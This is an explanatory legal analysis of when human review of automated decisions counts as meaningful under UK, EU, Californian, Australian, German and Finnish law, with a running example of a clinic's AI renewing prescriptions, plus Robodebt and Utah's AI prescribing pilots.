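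British law puts the weight on the decision. Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, the British version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Articles 22A to 22D replaced the old Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". (DUAA is the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which made it.)

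The articles apply to significant decisions, meaning those with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. Article 22C lets an organisation fully automate such a decision if it tells the person about the decision and enables them to comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Article 22B is much stricter about sensitive data, including health data. It prohibits solely automated significant decisions based on such data unless the person has explicitly consented to all the processing behind the decision, or there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. Real human review therefore removes some duties for a lender using ordinary financial data, whereas a clinic may need it for its service to be lawful.

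LOTI, which helps London's local authorities use technology, points out in *Humans in the lead* (2026) that human review appears twice in these rules. Review before a decision can take the case outside the rules on solely automated decisions, while review after a complaint is one of the safeguards for cases inside them. An organisation cannot substitute one for the other. The ICO gives the example of a bank whose software sets credit limits and whose staff look at a case only if the customer challenges it. Those decisions are solely automated, however well staff handle challenges.

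The example comes from the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance of 31 March. (ADM is automated decision-making.) According to the draft, involvement is meaningful only if the reviewer:

- assesses the decision before it applies to the person, while she can still change it
- has the discretion and authority to alter it
- has the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
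- takes into account the relevant data and factors behind it.

Slaughter and May, a law firm, notes that the draft emphasises the reviewer's capacity more than before. The ICO also wants organisations to consider how much a decision relies on *profiling*, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour, because a reviewer may struggle to explain or challenge a complex profile. Article 22A requires them to consider this.

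The reviewer has to meet these conditions in every case. The ICO rejects ad hoc spot checks because the cases nobody checks have no human involvement. A sampling audit therefore cannot turn automatic decisions into human ones. If the clinic's prescriber audits 50 of the month's 1,000 prescriptions, all 1,000 are still solely automated, because she does not review 950 of them and reads the other 50 only after they have taken effect.

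Building the system doesn't count as human involvement either, because the builders finish before any case arrives. Typing in the data doesn't count for the same purpose. The ICO took a similar position in a November 2026 report on AI agents that run advertising campaigns. Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising* explains that the ICO considers looking at a campaign's results afterwards insufficient, and that it warns that some human involvement will not necessarily take a decision outside the rules.

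### Fixed rules and the system's own decisions

The rules apply only if the system makes a decision, and the ICO does not count everything a computer does as one. If a shop chooses to accept some payment cards and refuse others, the till only applies a decision that a person made. By contrast, a lettings platform makes a decision about someone when it evaluates her rental history, ratings from landlords and payment behaviour to determine whether she may rent an expensive flat.

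On this reading, the NHS software that cancels prescriptions after a patient's death probably makes no decision. The same may be true of a clinic rule that holds back every request after the medication review date, if a clinician chose the rule and set the date. The AI's proposal to issue ramipril is different because it depends on an assessment of the patient's tests and ordering pattern.

Many real systems fall between these examples. Suppose a lender's staff write a scorecard that awards 20 points for a steady job, deducts 30 for a missed payment and refuses anyone below 50. The scorecard seems closer to the lettings platform than to a fixed rule because it evaluates an individual from her personal data, even though people set every number. If human authorship were enough to make it a fixed rule, almost any software without machine learning would escape the rules on automated decisions,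 and the ICO's point that designing a system does not count as involvement would mean very little.

The draft may still change. The consultation closed on 29 May, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the ICO expected to publish the final guidance in the summer. It does not seem to have done so, since in November the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* still described the ICO's guidance on automated decision-making as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice should follow in 2027, and will carry more weight because courts must take it into account. For now, organisations have the binding text of Articles 22A to 22D and the ICO's provisional view of it.

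### When a credit score is the decision

The EU still has the older form of the rule, Article 22 of the GDPR, which prohibits solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. An obvious way around the prohibition is for one company to calculate a score and a person at another to make the decision.

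The Court of Justice of the European Union largely ruled out this approach in *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a lender a poor score for a loan applicant, and the lender refused the loan. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

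The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter a contract. The German court that referred the case had reported that lenders refused almost every consumer loan application with a poor score. The judges also worried about a gap in protection if only the lender's choice counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had produced it.

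Suppose a supplier in the EU sends clinics a "safe to renew" score for each patient, and prescribers almost always follow it. By the court's reasoning, the supplier could be making decisions about patients, even though prescribers sign the prescriptions and the supplier has no contact with patients. The court didn't specify how strongly a prescriber must rely on the score, but a score that a doctor treats as one consideration among several should fall outside the judgment. British courts don't have to follow the judgment because it postdates the UK's departure from the EU, though the ICO also defines a decision broadly, as a conclusion that may influence the actions people take.

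The European Commission has tried to loosen Article 22 through its *digital omnibus*, a package of amendments to EU technology law. AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects in *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) that the Commission wants to abandon Article 22's general ban. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, says in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the proposal could have made it easier to justify automated decisions as necessary for a contract. EDRi welcomed a compromise text in which the Council, representing the member states' governments, had deleted the change.

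The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* summarises amendments on scientific research, data breaches and sensitive data in AI systems but mentions none to Article 22, which suggests that the Council kept the deletion. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations will begin only after the European Parliament has settled its position. For now, Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment still apply, and employers have much less freedom to reject applicants by software alone in the EU than in the UK.

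### Oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act works differently, because an organisation cannot avoid it by having a person make the decision. It applies to AI systems the act classes as high-risk, whether they suggest decisions or commit them automatically. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

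Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each case. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for police and border authorities. In other uses, a person could supervise a thousand automatic decisions and intervene in three. A service could therefore comply with Article 14 and still make solely automated decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits.

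Article 6 of the EU AI Act exempts some decision-support systems from the high-risk category. A system for a listed purpose such as recruitment is not high-risk if it does not materially influence the outcome, for example because it only does preparatory work. Software that converts CVs to a standard format might qualify, but software that scores candidates would not, because the exemption never covers systems that profile people.

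Article 14 and the other high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the AI part of the omnibus has delayed them. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval in June. The new dates, given in The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety certification, including many medical devices.

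### California's definition

California's privacy regulator defines human involvement by three conditions in section 7001 of title 11 of the California Code of Regulations. The person must know how to interpret and use the technology's output, must review and analyse that output along with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision. If any of these is missing, the business is using "automated decisionmaking technology". If it does so for a significant decision in areas such as lending, housing, jobs or healthcare, it generally has to notify people, explain the decision on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

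The words "any other relevant information" matter most. A manager who carefully analyses a candidate's score but never opens the application still fails the test. An earlier draft also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human's decision. It would have included many systems like SCHUFA's even when a person considered the whole file, but the final version does not.

### The tests side by side

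| Test | What the reviewer needs | Is review of every case necessary? | If the test is not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA criteria | A way to check the basis of each recommendation, and time to do so | The test covers the software's intended use, not individual reviews | The software is a medical device |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D, with the ICO's draft | Authority, training, the relevant data, and a chance to change the outcome before it applies | Yes | Safeguards apply, and strict limits if the data are sensitive |
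| EU GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | Real influence over the outcome, without drawing strongly on an automated score | Yes | The decision is unlawful unless an exception applies |
| AI Act Article 14 | The ability to understand, override and stop the system | No, except for most remote biometric identification | A high-risk system breaches the act |
| California's definition | Understanding of the output, analysis of it with other information, and authority | Yes | People get notice, an explanation and often an opt-out |

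If the supplier of the clinic's suggest-only service also sold the software in the United States, the AI would meet the first two FDA criteria because it reads test results and dates from the record. It is less certain to meet the third. When the AI proposes issuing 28 days of ramipril, it gives a single answer, which is fine if nothing else would be appropriate. But if the patient's blood test is overdue, a doctor could also issue a week's supply or ask for the test first. The supplier would be safer if the AI ranked these options.

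Whether a product meets the fourth criterion depends on what its screen shows. The message "no problems found" alone is unlikely to satisfy the FDA, but a list of the test results, their dates and any that are missing might. A fully compliant product would still propose the ramipril, because it cannot flag a letter as missing without information that the letter should exist.

In the UK, whether these decisions count as automated depends largely on how much time the clinic gives its prescriber to review them. A prescriber who spends a minute on each request, opens the record and sometimes refuses is meaningfully involved. If the clinic gives her too few hours, she will leave many requests unread. The software's status in American law would stay the same, because the software hasn't changed. But in the ICO's view, the unread requests would be solely automated decisions, even though the prescriptions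 carry valid signatures. Since those decisions rest on health data, the clinic would be in breach of Article 22B unless it could show explicit consent or meet the conditions on law and public interest.

Under a 24-hour review window, only the requests the prescriber examines in time have human involvement, so a patient's legal position could depend on how busy the clinic was that day. Automatically committing only approvals doesn't avoid the problem, because the ICO's examples of legal effects include approving access to a public service as well as refusing it. The ICO also lists access to medical treatment among the effects that can make a decision significant. A wrongly issued blood thinner surely has a significant effect, while a repeat of a skin cream may not. The ICO advises organisations that cannot confidently tell such cases apart to apply the safeguards to all of them.

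California's test would produce much the same results as the UK's, but it would seldom apply in a clinic because the state's privacy act exempts most patient records that medical privacy law already covers.

### Whether the tests reward paperwork

Critics often complain that these tests favour organisations with good documents over those with good reviewers. Two of the FDA's examples give this complaint some support. In both, software searches a database of clinical studies and ranks approved treatments for a doctor. The cancer version meets the fourth criterion, but the depression version is a device, partly because the doctor cannot obtain the full study reports. Very few doctors would read those reports during an appointment, so making them available may change the software's legal status without changing any patient's treatment.

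The depression software has other defects, however. It doesn't identify the studies that best match the patient or show the warnings on the drugs' labels. A doctor could use both in a minute or two. The FDA also tells developers to put the most useful information first and avoid overloading the reader. So its documentation requirements are partly a formality and partly a real aid to review, and the guidance gives developers some reason to emphasize the information that helps doctors.

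The complaint is weaker against the British test, because Article 22A concerns what happened when the decision was made. The recruitment reviews described earlier would have looked fine in a policy document, and the ICO came to doubt them because it asked how managers worked. But the ICO will never question most organisations this way, so their own descriptions of their reviews will usually go unchallenged.

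Some paperwork also makes sham review easier to expose. The public knows that Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial only because the time was recorded. The ICO wants organisations to keep a record of how a person was involved. A log that the software creates while the reviewer works is much better evidence of this than a ticked box marked "reviewed".

The share of proposals she accepts is limited evidence of how carefully she reviews them. The clinic's AI is right 98% of the time, so a perfect reviewer would accept 98% of its proposals, while one who signed everything unread would accept 100%. A regulator who took near-total agreement as proof of rubber-stamping would penalise the best reviewers of accurate systems. Nor would a few overrides prove real review, since a reviewer could reject 20 requests at random.

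The more serious weakness is that none of the tests measures whether review prevents errors. In the earlier example, the prescriber's reviews reduced errors only from 20 a month to 19.8. She can still satisfy the ICO's conditions and California's if she reads each record and has the authority to refuse. A clinic that committed the AI's decisions automatically, with a tenth of the errors, would satisfy neither. This is defensible if the law is meant to give people a decision-maker who can listen and make exceptions, but much harder to defend if it is meant to keep them safe. Legislators have mostly not said which purpose they intend.

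The British government could narrow the gap without a new act. Article 22D allows ministers, with Parliament's approval, to specify when human involvement counts as meaningful and when it does not. They could rule that human review is not meaningful in any service that has never tested its reviewers with planted errors, or whose reviewers miss most of them. They could also rule that a quick glance at a summary is enough.

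## When the law lets a machine decide

The tests for meaningful involvement determine which duties follow when nobody reviews a decision, but not whether a machine may make that decision at all. Statutes and licences give power to a particular person or office. An Australian tax act, for example, lets "the Commissioner" cancel interest on a debt, and prescribing rules let a licensed practitioner sign a prescription. Software cannot hold an office or a licence, so an organisation that wants to commit such decisions automatically needs a legal basis for treating the software's output as the decision of whoever holds the power.

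### Officials who decide for a minister

Governments faced a similar problem before computers, because no minister can personally make every decision that legislation assigns to her. The English Court of Appeal addressed this problem in *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943). An official had signed a wartime notice requisitioning a food company's factory, and the company objected that the people who legally held the power had never considered its case. The court upheld the notice. Under what lawyers now call the *Carltona principle*, a decision that an official makes for a minister counts as the minister's own.

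Illingworth explains in *Medieval institutions* that the power stays with the minister and the official acts as her "alter ego", so strictly speaking this is not delegation. The minister therefore answers for the official's mistakes. Parliament can question her about them, and she can question the official and, if necessary, discipline him.

The practical reason for the Carltona principle applies to software too, since a minister cannot personally decide a department's million cases. The rest of the reasoning applies less well, because a minister can take responsibility for buying a system but cannot discipline it or rely on its account of why it refused a particular claimant. Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, warns in *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to British government lawyers, that nobody can assume the principle extends to automated systems, or that a statutory power to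 delegate to a person allows "delegation" to a machine. Legislators seldom had automation in mind when they wrote the statutes. Sales thinks this may matter little if AI advises an official who actively decides, but raises a real question if no person takes part in the individual case.

A lecture does not bind courts, and a judge could reason the other way. Butler argues in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government* that the rule against delegation has become permissive and lets officials delegate a great deal of decision-making. A court that accepts a decision by a junior official might also accept one by software that the official supervises.

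But the Carltona principle has limits even for people. Daly's *Personal Ministerial Powers, Delegation and Soft Law* discusses statutes that require a minister to act personally. One example is *Davis v Minister for Immigration* (2023), in which Australian officials had screened requests for a minister to use a personal power to help migrants. The High Court of Australia held that the officials had exceeded their authority by rejecting requests based on their own judgment of the public interest, which the statute left to the minister alone. An AI system that chose which requests the minister saw would face the same objection, even if she decided every case that reached her.

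### The tax letter that nobody read

A court may also find that a machine's output is not a decision at all. The leading case is the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), which concerned a form letter, not AI. Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest. In November 2014 his accountant asked the office to cancel all the interest. The official handling the request, Ian Celantano, had the authority to do this but did not realise it. He agreed that Pintarich could have until 30 January to pay the tax. He then typed details into a computer template and did not read the letter it generated before it went out.

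According to the letter, the tax office agreed to accept A$839,115.43, a "payout figure" that included interest but was only about A$17,000 more than the tax alone. Pintarich gave the letter to his bank, borrowed money based on it and paid on time. The tax office then told him he still owed the rest of the interest, and in May 2015 it demanded another A$344,604.90. A year later it cancelled some of the interest, partly because its letter had misled him. Pintarich argued that the letter had already cancelled the interest and that the office had no power to decide again.

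All three judges thought Pintarich's reading of the letter was the natural one, but two of them ruled against him. They held that a decision to cancel interest requires "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as an outward act expressing it. Celantano had concluded only that Pintarich could have more time to pay. Nobody had reached a conclusion about the interest, so nobody had made the decision that the letter announced. The majority accepted that this might seem unfair, but expected such cases to be rare.

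Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether the conduct was within the office's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. Celantano was doing his job, had the necessary authority and meant to send a letter. Kerr thought the office could not have disowned the letter if Celantano had dictated it and then signed a typist's mistake without checking, and that using a template made no difference. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) notes that Kerr accepted the majority's test as a fair description of most decisions but doubted its use in every context. Australian departments already relied on automated systems for bulk decisions, and he did not believe cases like this would stay rare.

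The dissent is more convincing about who should bear the risk. The tax office chose the template and could have read the letter, whereas Pintarich could not have known what Celantano had in mind. An agency needs some way to undo a mistake that costs the public A$335,000. But as Kerr pointed out, Australian law sometimes lets an agency treat a decision as invalid because of a serious legal error, and the tax office chose not to argue this. The majority's rule let the office say there was nothing to correct, and left Pintarich to pay for the office's error.

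The High Court refused to hear an appeal, as Campbell (2018) reports in *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*. Sladen Legal's *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich* describes how the tax office then adopted the requirement of a mental process as its own position. The majority had called its test a general one that might not suit every issue, so later courts have some room to treat a system that evaluates cases as different from a letter template. But if they apply the test literally, a fully automatic grant of a benefit is not a decision unless a statute makes it one. The test could also cause trouble for suggest-only services, because it is hard to say that an official who approves 80 proposals unread has reached a conclusion on each one, even though each approval is an outward act.

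### Statutes that make a computer's decision count

Legislators can give computer decisions legal effect. Daly observes in *Accountable Automated Decision-making* that such a provision undercuts the argument that a machine's decision does not count as a decision. The United Kingdom, Australia, Germany and Finland have all passed such provisions, but with very different limits.

| Provision | What a computer may decide | Who answers for an error |
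|---|---|---|
| UK Social Security Act 1998, section 2 | Benefit decisions that belong to the Secretary of State | The Secretary of State, with an official responsible for the computer's operation |
| Australian Migration Act 1958, section 495A | Anything the minister may or must decide under the migration laws it covers | The minister, as if she had decided |
| German Administrative Procedure Act, section 35a | Decisions that another law allows authorities to automate, if they involve no discretion or margin of judgment | The authority that issues the decision |
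| German tax code, section 155 | Tax assessments that give no reason for an official to look at them | The tax office |
| Finnish Administrative Procedure Act, as amended in 2023 | Matters that need no case-by-case assessment, or for which an official has already made one | The authority, and the officials who approved its rules |

Section 2 of Britain's *Social Security Act 1998* lets a computer make decisions across most of the benefits system, including on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The section does not exclude decisions that call for judgment. The official responsible for the computer's "operation" might only have to keep it running properly, rather than answer for each outcome.

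The government has been cautious about using this power, or at least about acknowledging that it does. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), by the law reform charity JUSTICE, reported that the benefits department denied making automated decisions and said it automated only rules-based steps. JUSTICE replied that the automation was still causing significant errors in decisions. Section 2 would not make every fully automatic system lawful. *Good decision making*, an article in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, warns that a lack of human oversight could still make the department's decisions unlawful.

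Australia's section 495A dates from 2001, according to LSJ's *Computer says no*. It lets the immigration minister arrange for computer programs under her control to make decisions, which she "is taken to have" made herself (text reproduced in Levingston 2014, *DIBP administrative decisions by computer*). This is a legal fiction, since the minister will probably never hear of the applicant, but it is useful because it gives the applicant a decision and a decision-maker to challenge. The department cannot say, as the tax office did, that nobody decided. Section 495B lets the minister substitute a more favourable decision if the program was not working correctly.

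The immigration department's statute allows it to automate decisions both to grant and to refuse visas, but the department has chosen to automate only grants. It told a trade publication that computers contribute to decisions to grant visas, including student visas, but that an officer always makes the decision to refuse one (The Koala News' *Home Affairs confirms computer-assisted processing used in student visa system*).

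The current advice to Australian departments is stricter than these older provisions. OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), from the office that drafts the country's federal bills, explains that a system needs express legislative authority to make a decision under an act. The act must also nominate someone, by title, as ultimately responsible for the decision. This is usually the minister or the head of an agency, who can defend the decision in court and change the system but may know nothing about the case. The nomination reliably provides one of the three kinds of accountability described earlier, which is someone to bear the consequences. The person affected still depends on the system's records for the reasons.

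### Keeping discretion with people

When a statute lets a computer decide, the other rules about how to decide still apply. An official who has discretion must consider the individual case and be willing to depart from a general policy. If she refuses to, she *fetters* her discretion, and a court can overturn her decision. A system that applies the same criteria to everyone fetters discretion by design. Sales suggests that automating a discretionary power without oversight by the official who holds it may be unlawful, and that AI might instead pick out cases for her to consider closely. He also sees some value in uniformity, because courts increasingly expect governments to apply their published policies consistently.

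Germany draws the line in the statute itself. Since 2017, section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act has allowed a fully automatic decision only if another law permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgment. Suppose one law says that an office must renew a permit if the holder has paid the fee and has no convictions, and another says that it may renew the permit if this serves the public interest. The office could ask the legislature for permission to automate the first kind of renewal, but section 35a would rule out the second. If the ramipril request fell under this act, it would have to go to a person, because whether a medicine suits a patient is a matter of judgment. (Canada limits automation by a system's likely impact instead, which the next section covers.)

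The German tax code has more detailed rules for running an automatic service. A tax office can assess a return without human involvement unless there is a reason for an official to look at it. Risk filters find some of these reasons, such as an unusual deduction. Because the filters may miss others, the code also requires officials to check a sufficient number of randomly chosen returns and lets them choose any other return to examine. The filters must be tested regularly to see whether they work. The authorities may keep the details of the filters secret where publishing them would help people evade tax.

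Taxpayers can also take themselves out of the automatic process by writing an explanation in a field of the return provided for this purpose, which an official then has to deal with. The clinic could easily do something similar by adding a box labelled "Has anything changed?" to its request form. The ramipril patient could then write that the hospital had stopped the drug, and any answer would send her request to a prescriber. This would be one of the few safeguards that could catch the missing letter, because the patient can supply information that is not in the record.

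Finland's rules on automated decisions took effect in May 2023. An authority can automate a matter that needs no case-by-case assessment, or finish a case automatically once an official has assessed the parts that do. People must write the decision rules in advance on the basis of the law, which seems to exclude a model that has learned its criteria from past cases. Anyone who does not get everything they asked for must generally be able to have a person review the decision free of charge. Accountability was a particular concern in Finland because its constitution makes civil servants answerable for the lawfulness of their official acts, and if no civil servant decides a case, nobody can be held to account. The legislation therefore requires the authority to document its rules and formally approve the system before using it, so that the officials who did this work can be held responsible.

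*Evolving AI-based automation* (Galetta and Hofmann, 2023) describes two ways for automated decisions to comply with the constitutional principles of EU law. Legislators can set out in some detail how the system must work, or someone can review its output, and a government can do both. Germany and Finland rely heavily on rules made in advance and keep human review mainly for disputed cases and those the rules do not fit. Such rules suit fixed calculations much better than the clinic's AI, because its designers could not specify in advance exactly when it will propose issuing a drug.

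### Robodebt and the missing legal authority

Reserving discretionary decisions for people would not have prevented Robodebt, Australia's best-known failure of automated government, because its central calculation needed no judgment. The scheme, which began about ten years ago, claimed back welfare payments that people had supposedly received in error. Entitlement depended on fortnightly earnings, but the tax office held only totals for a year or some other longer period. If a total did not match what a person had reported, and they did not supply payslips or other evidence, the system spread the total evenly across the fortnights.

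Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. She averaged A$1,000 a fortnight over the year, so the system would count A$1,000 of income in each of the 13 fortnights when she had none. It would then bill her for benefits she was fully entitled to.

The division was correct, but an average could not prove what she had earned in any particular fortnight, and the government had no legal power to claim a debt without proof that she owed it. Its power to use computers did not change that. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) recounts that Australian social security law has let the social security department arrange for computer programs to make decisions since 2001. Such a provision can make a program's decision count as the department's, but the department still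 needs legal authority to make that decision. An official who signed off on the debt using the same average would have had no more authority than the software.

In 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that one of these debts was invalid. In 2021 the court approved a settlement in which the government agreed to refund the money and pay compensation. The court put the unlawful claims at a minimum of A$1.76 billion against about 433,000 people, many of whom had already paid debts they did not owe. In July 2023 a royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, found the scheme unlawful (Kate Chaney, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, 2026).

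The royal commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, with a clear way to seek review, plain explanations of how each system works, and publication of its rules so experts can examine them. It also proposed a body to audit the systems. The Attorney-General's Department found 46 instances of acts that authorise automated decisions, some with safeguards and some without. It held a consultation that ended in January 2025, according to its summary, *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025).

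The framework still does not exist. In July 2026 the government put the Attorney-General in charge of developing it (iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*). On 7 September Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill, which would require agencies to tell people about automation and let humans override it. The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is still consulting on its own plan, according to Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026).

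Other changes are going ahead before the framework is in place. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's privacy act must describe their use of automated decisions in their privacy policies (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Automated Decision Making*, 2025). This will help people find out about a system like Robodebt, but complying with this rule does not make the decisions themselves lawful. A bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, as proposed, would allow computers to make discretionary decisions as well as calculations (Barlow, in *NDIS reform bill proposes unprecedented automation of discretionary government decisions*), which would be almost the opposite of Germany's approach.

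### Lending within limits set by a bank's board

A private company usually has more freedom, because the power to decide belongs to the company. The law doesn't require any particular person to approve a loan, so a bank's board can choose who or what approves it. For example, the board might let a credit engine approve unsecured loans of up to £10,000 for applicants above a certain score, with a ceiling of £2 million a month, and send everything else to human underwriters. The board has decided in advance what kinds of loans the bank will make, and the engine works out which applications qualify. The lender's duties on discrimination, explanations and automated decisions still apply.

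Private law has also been more willing than the majority in *Pintarich* to accept a transaction made without human thought. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that software had made at about 250 times the market price after a fault at an exchange. The exchange reversed the trades the next day, but the court held that the contracts were binding. It looked at what the programmer knew and intended to determine whether anyone had knowingly exploited a mistake, since the program had no knowledge. If a bank's engine approved a £15,000 loan by mistake and the customer accepted it in good faith, the bank would find it hard to argue that nobody had decided to lend. The engine's limit binds the bank's staff and systems, but the customer cannot see it.

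The bank therefore answers to the customer, and bears the loss if the borrower should never have qualified. Supervisors also want a person inside the bank to answer for the model. Since May 2024, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, has applied its *Model risk management principles for banks* to banks permitted to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. The principles make the board responsible for setting up a framework for managing models and deciding how much model risk to accept. A named senior manager takes overall responsibility for the framework. The principles also call for people independent of the developers to validate models, with more scrutiny for the most important models.

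That manager did not personally approve the £15,000 loan, just as an Australian minister does not personally approve a visa. But she controls the testing, the limits and the staff, and the regulator can ask whether she took reasonable steps to prevent a failure. This is a fairer basis for blame than the signature of an underwriter who had 18 seconds to read the file.

### Prescriptions without a prescriber

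A clinic's board cannot follow the bank's example, because the right to prescribe belongs to individual practitioners. Even if the board sets limits on the AI, insures against its errors and accepts full responsibility for them, the prescription will still lack an authorised prescriber.

Electronic repeat dispensing offers a limited way around this in England. A prescriber who has signed for 13 issues of ramipril has already made the prescribing decision, so the clinic could let an AI system withhold an issue when something looks wrong, without the system prescribing anything. The prescriber would be responsible for authorising the series, and the clinic would be responsible if its software wrongly withheld an issue. But this works only for patients whose treatment is stable enough for the prescriber to authorise months of it at once.

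Utah suspended the rule for Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions, through a *regulatory mitigation agreement*. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes the agreement, which involves the company, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and its Division of Professional Licensing. The state makes exceptions for the pilot to its laws on professional licensing, scope of practice, professional conduct and prescribing by telehealth, but does not give the AI a licence. The AI may renew about 190 common medicines that a licensed clinician first prescribed, including drugs for blood pressure, so it could handle a ramipril request.

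An agreement like this is quicker to make than a statute and easier to withdraw. It covers one company for a limited time, and the state can attach conditions, such as a period of full review by doctors. But it also lets officials set aside a profession's rules with little public debate. HealthDay (2026) reports that Utah's Medical Licensing Board protested that nobody had consulted it about Doctronic and warned that the pilot put residents at risk. The state kept the pilot but removed two drugs from the list.

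Utah also cannot suspend federal law, so the federal rule on who may prescribe controlled drugs still applies. The FDA could also regulate the software as a medical device, because a program that renews prescriptions without a clinician is unlikely to count as exempt decision support. According to Dinsmore, the FDA declined to comment on the pilot and said the matter was outside its purview. If the agency reversed that position, the state's agreement would not protect the company.

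In October 2026 Utah went further and let Nolla Health use AI to write new prescriptions for eight topical acne medicines. HealthDay reports that the state waived its requirement for a licensed prescriber. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, told the Los Angeles Times that each prescription will still carry a clinician's name, although no person writes it.

The Utah arrangement is odd because it is unclear what the clinician named on the prescriptions has agreed to answer for. When Australian law treats a minister as having made a computer's decision, anyone can look up what that means. A clinician's name on a prescription normally means that she considered the patient, and a pharmacist who doubts the dose would expect her to be able to explain it. If the Utah clinician is responsible for every prescription, she is a liability sink of the kind described earlier, with even less control than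 a doctor who has a minute to review each case. If she is responsible for none of them, her name misleads the people who rely on it. It would be more honest to state on the prescription that software issued it under a state pilot, and to name the company and a doctor who can be reached about it.

Suspending a licensing rule does not by itself stop an injured patient from suing for negligence. She would probably sue Nolla, and perhaps also the named clinician and the doctors who check the AI's work. A court would judge a doctor against what a reasonably competent doctor would have done. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, wants AI that practises alone to meet the same high standards as humans, and doubts that it can. A court would have to decide whether to compare the program to a competent doctor or to judge the company by how carefully it built, tested and supervised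 the system.

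## Which decisions count as low-risk

Utah officials limited each of the state's two AI prescribing pilots to a list of drugs. They were right to judge how risky each type of decision is, such as renewing an acne cream, before any patient makes a request. The risk depends on what happens to people when the decision is wrong.

An AI system's confidence score estimates how likely an answer is to be correct, not how much damage a wrong one would do. If a clinic's AI is right about blood thinners 999 times in 1,000, the remaining error could still cause a patient to bleed. The score also reflects only the information the AI has. It would probably be high for the ramipril request, because nothing in the record suggests that a hospital stopped the drug. The clinic should therefore first decide which types of decision it could ever commit automatically, then consider using confidence to select cases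 within those types, as the next section discusses.

Decision types have to be narrow. "Repeat prescriptions" is too broad to be a risk category because it covers both moisturisers and blood thinners. Because the model should not control permission to commit, ordinary software should be able to recognise each type from facts such as the drug, the dose, the patient's age and the date of their last blood test.

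### Six criteria

Whether a decision is low-risk depends first on how much harm a wrong decision could do. The worst plausible outcome matters more than the average one. Most patients who take an unnecessary blood thinner for a month come to no harm, but a few may bleed to death. A wrong decision can also harm people other than the applicant, such as a pedestrian hit by a driver who should have lost his licence because of his seizures.

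Some harms are reversible, but correcting a decision does not always undo its harm. A lender that wrongly refuses a mortgage can approve it a week later, but the buyer may have lost the house by then.

Even a reversible error does damage until somebody notices it, so the time it takes to detect an error is a separate criterion. Complaints expose wrongful refusals much sooner than wrongful approvals. A patient who should not have ramipril may therefore keep receiving it every 28 days until her next medication review, which could mean 13 prescriptions in a year.

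Germany excludes discretionary decisions for a legal reason, but discretion also matters for a practical one. If two good prescribers could reasonably reach different answers, nobody can be certain when the AI is wrong, so its measured error rate is much less informative than it appears.

The same error hurts some people more than others. A patient with dementia who lives alone may not notice that her tablets have changed, and may be unable to phone if they don't arrive. Her vulnerability increases the harm and delays its discovery.

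Finally, the risk depends on how easily people can appeal the decision. The Global Privacy Assembly (2025), an association of data protection authorities, passed a resolution that expresses particular concern about automated decisions people have no effective way to contest. A phone line that a clinician answers the same day is an effective way to appeal, but for most people a court case is not. Appeals also only help people who know that something went wrong.

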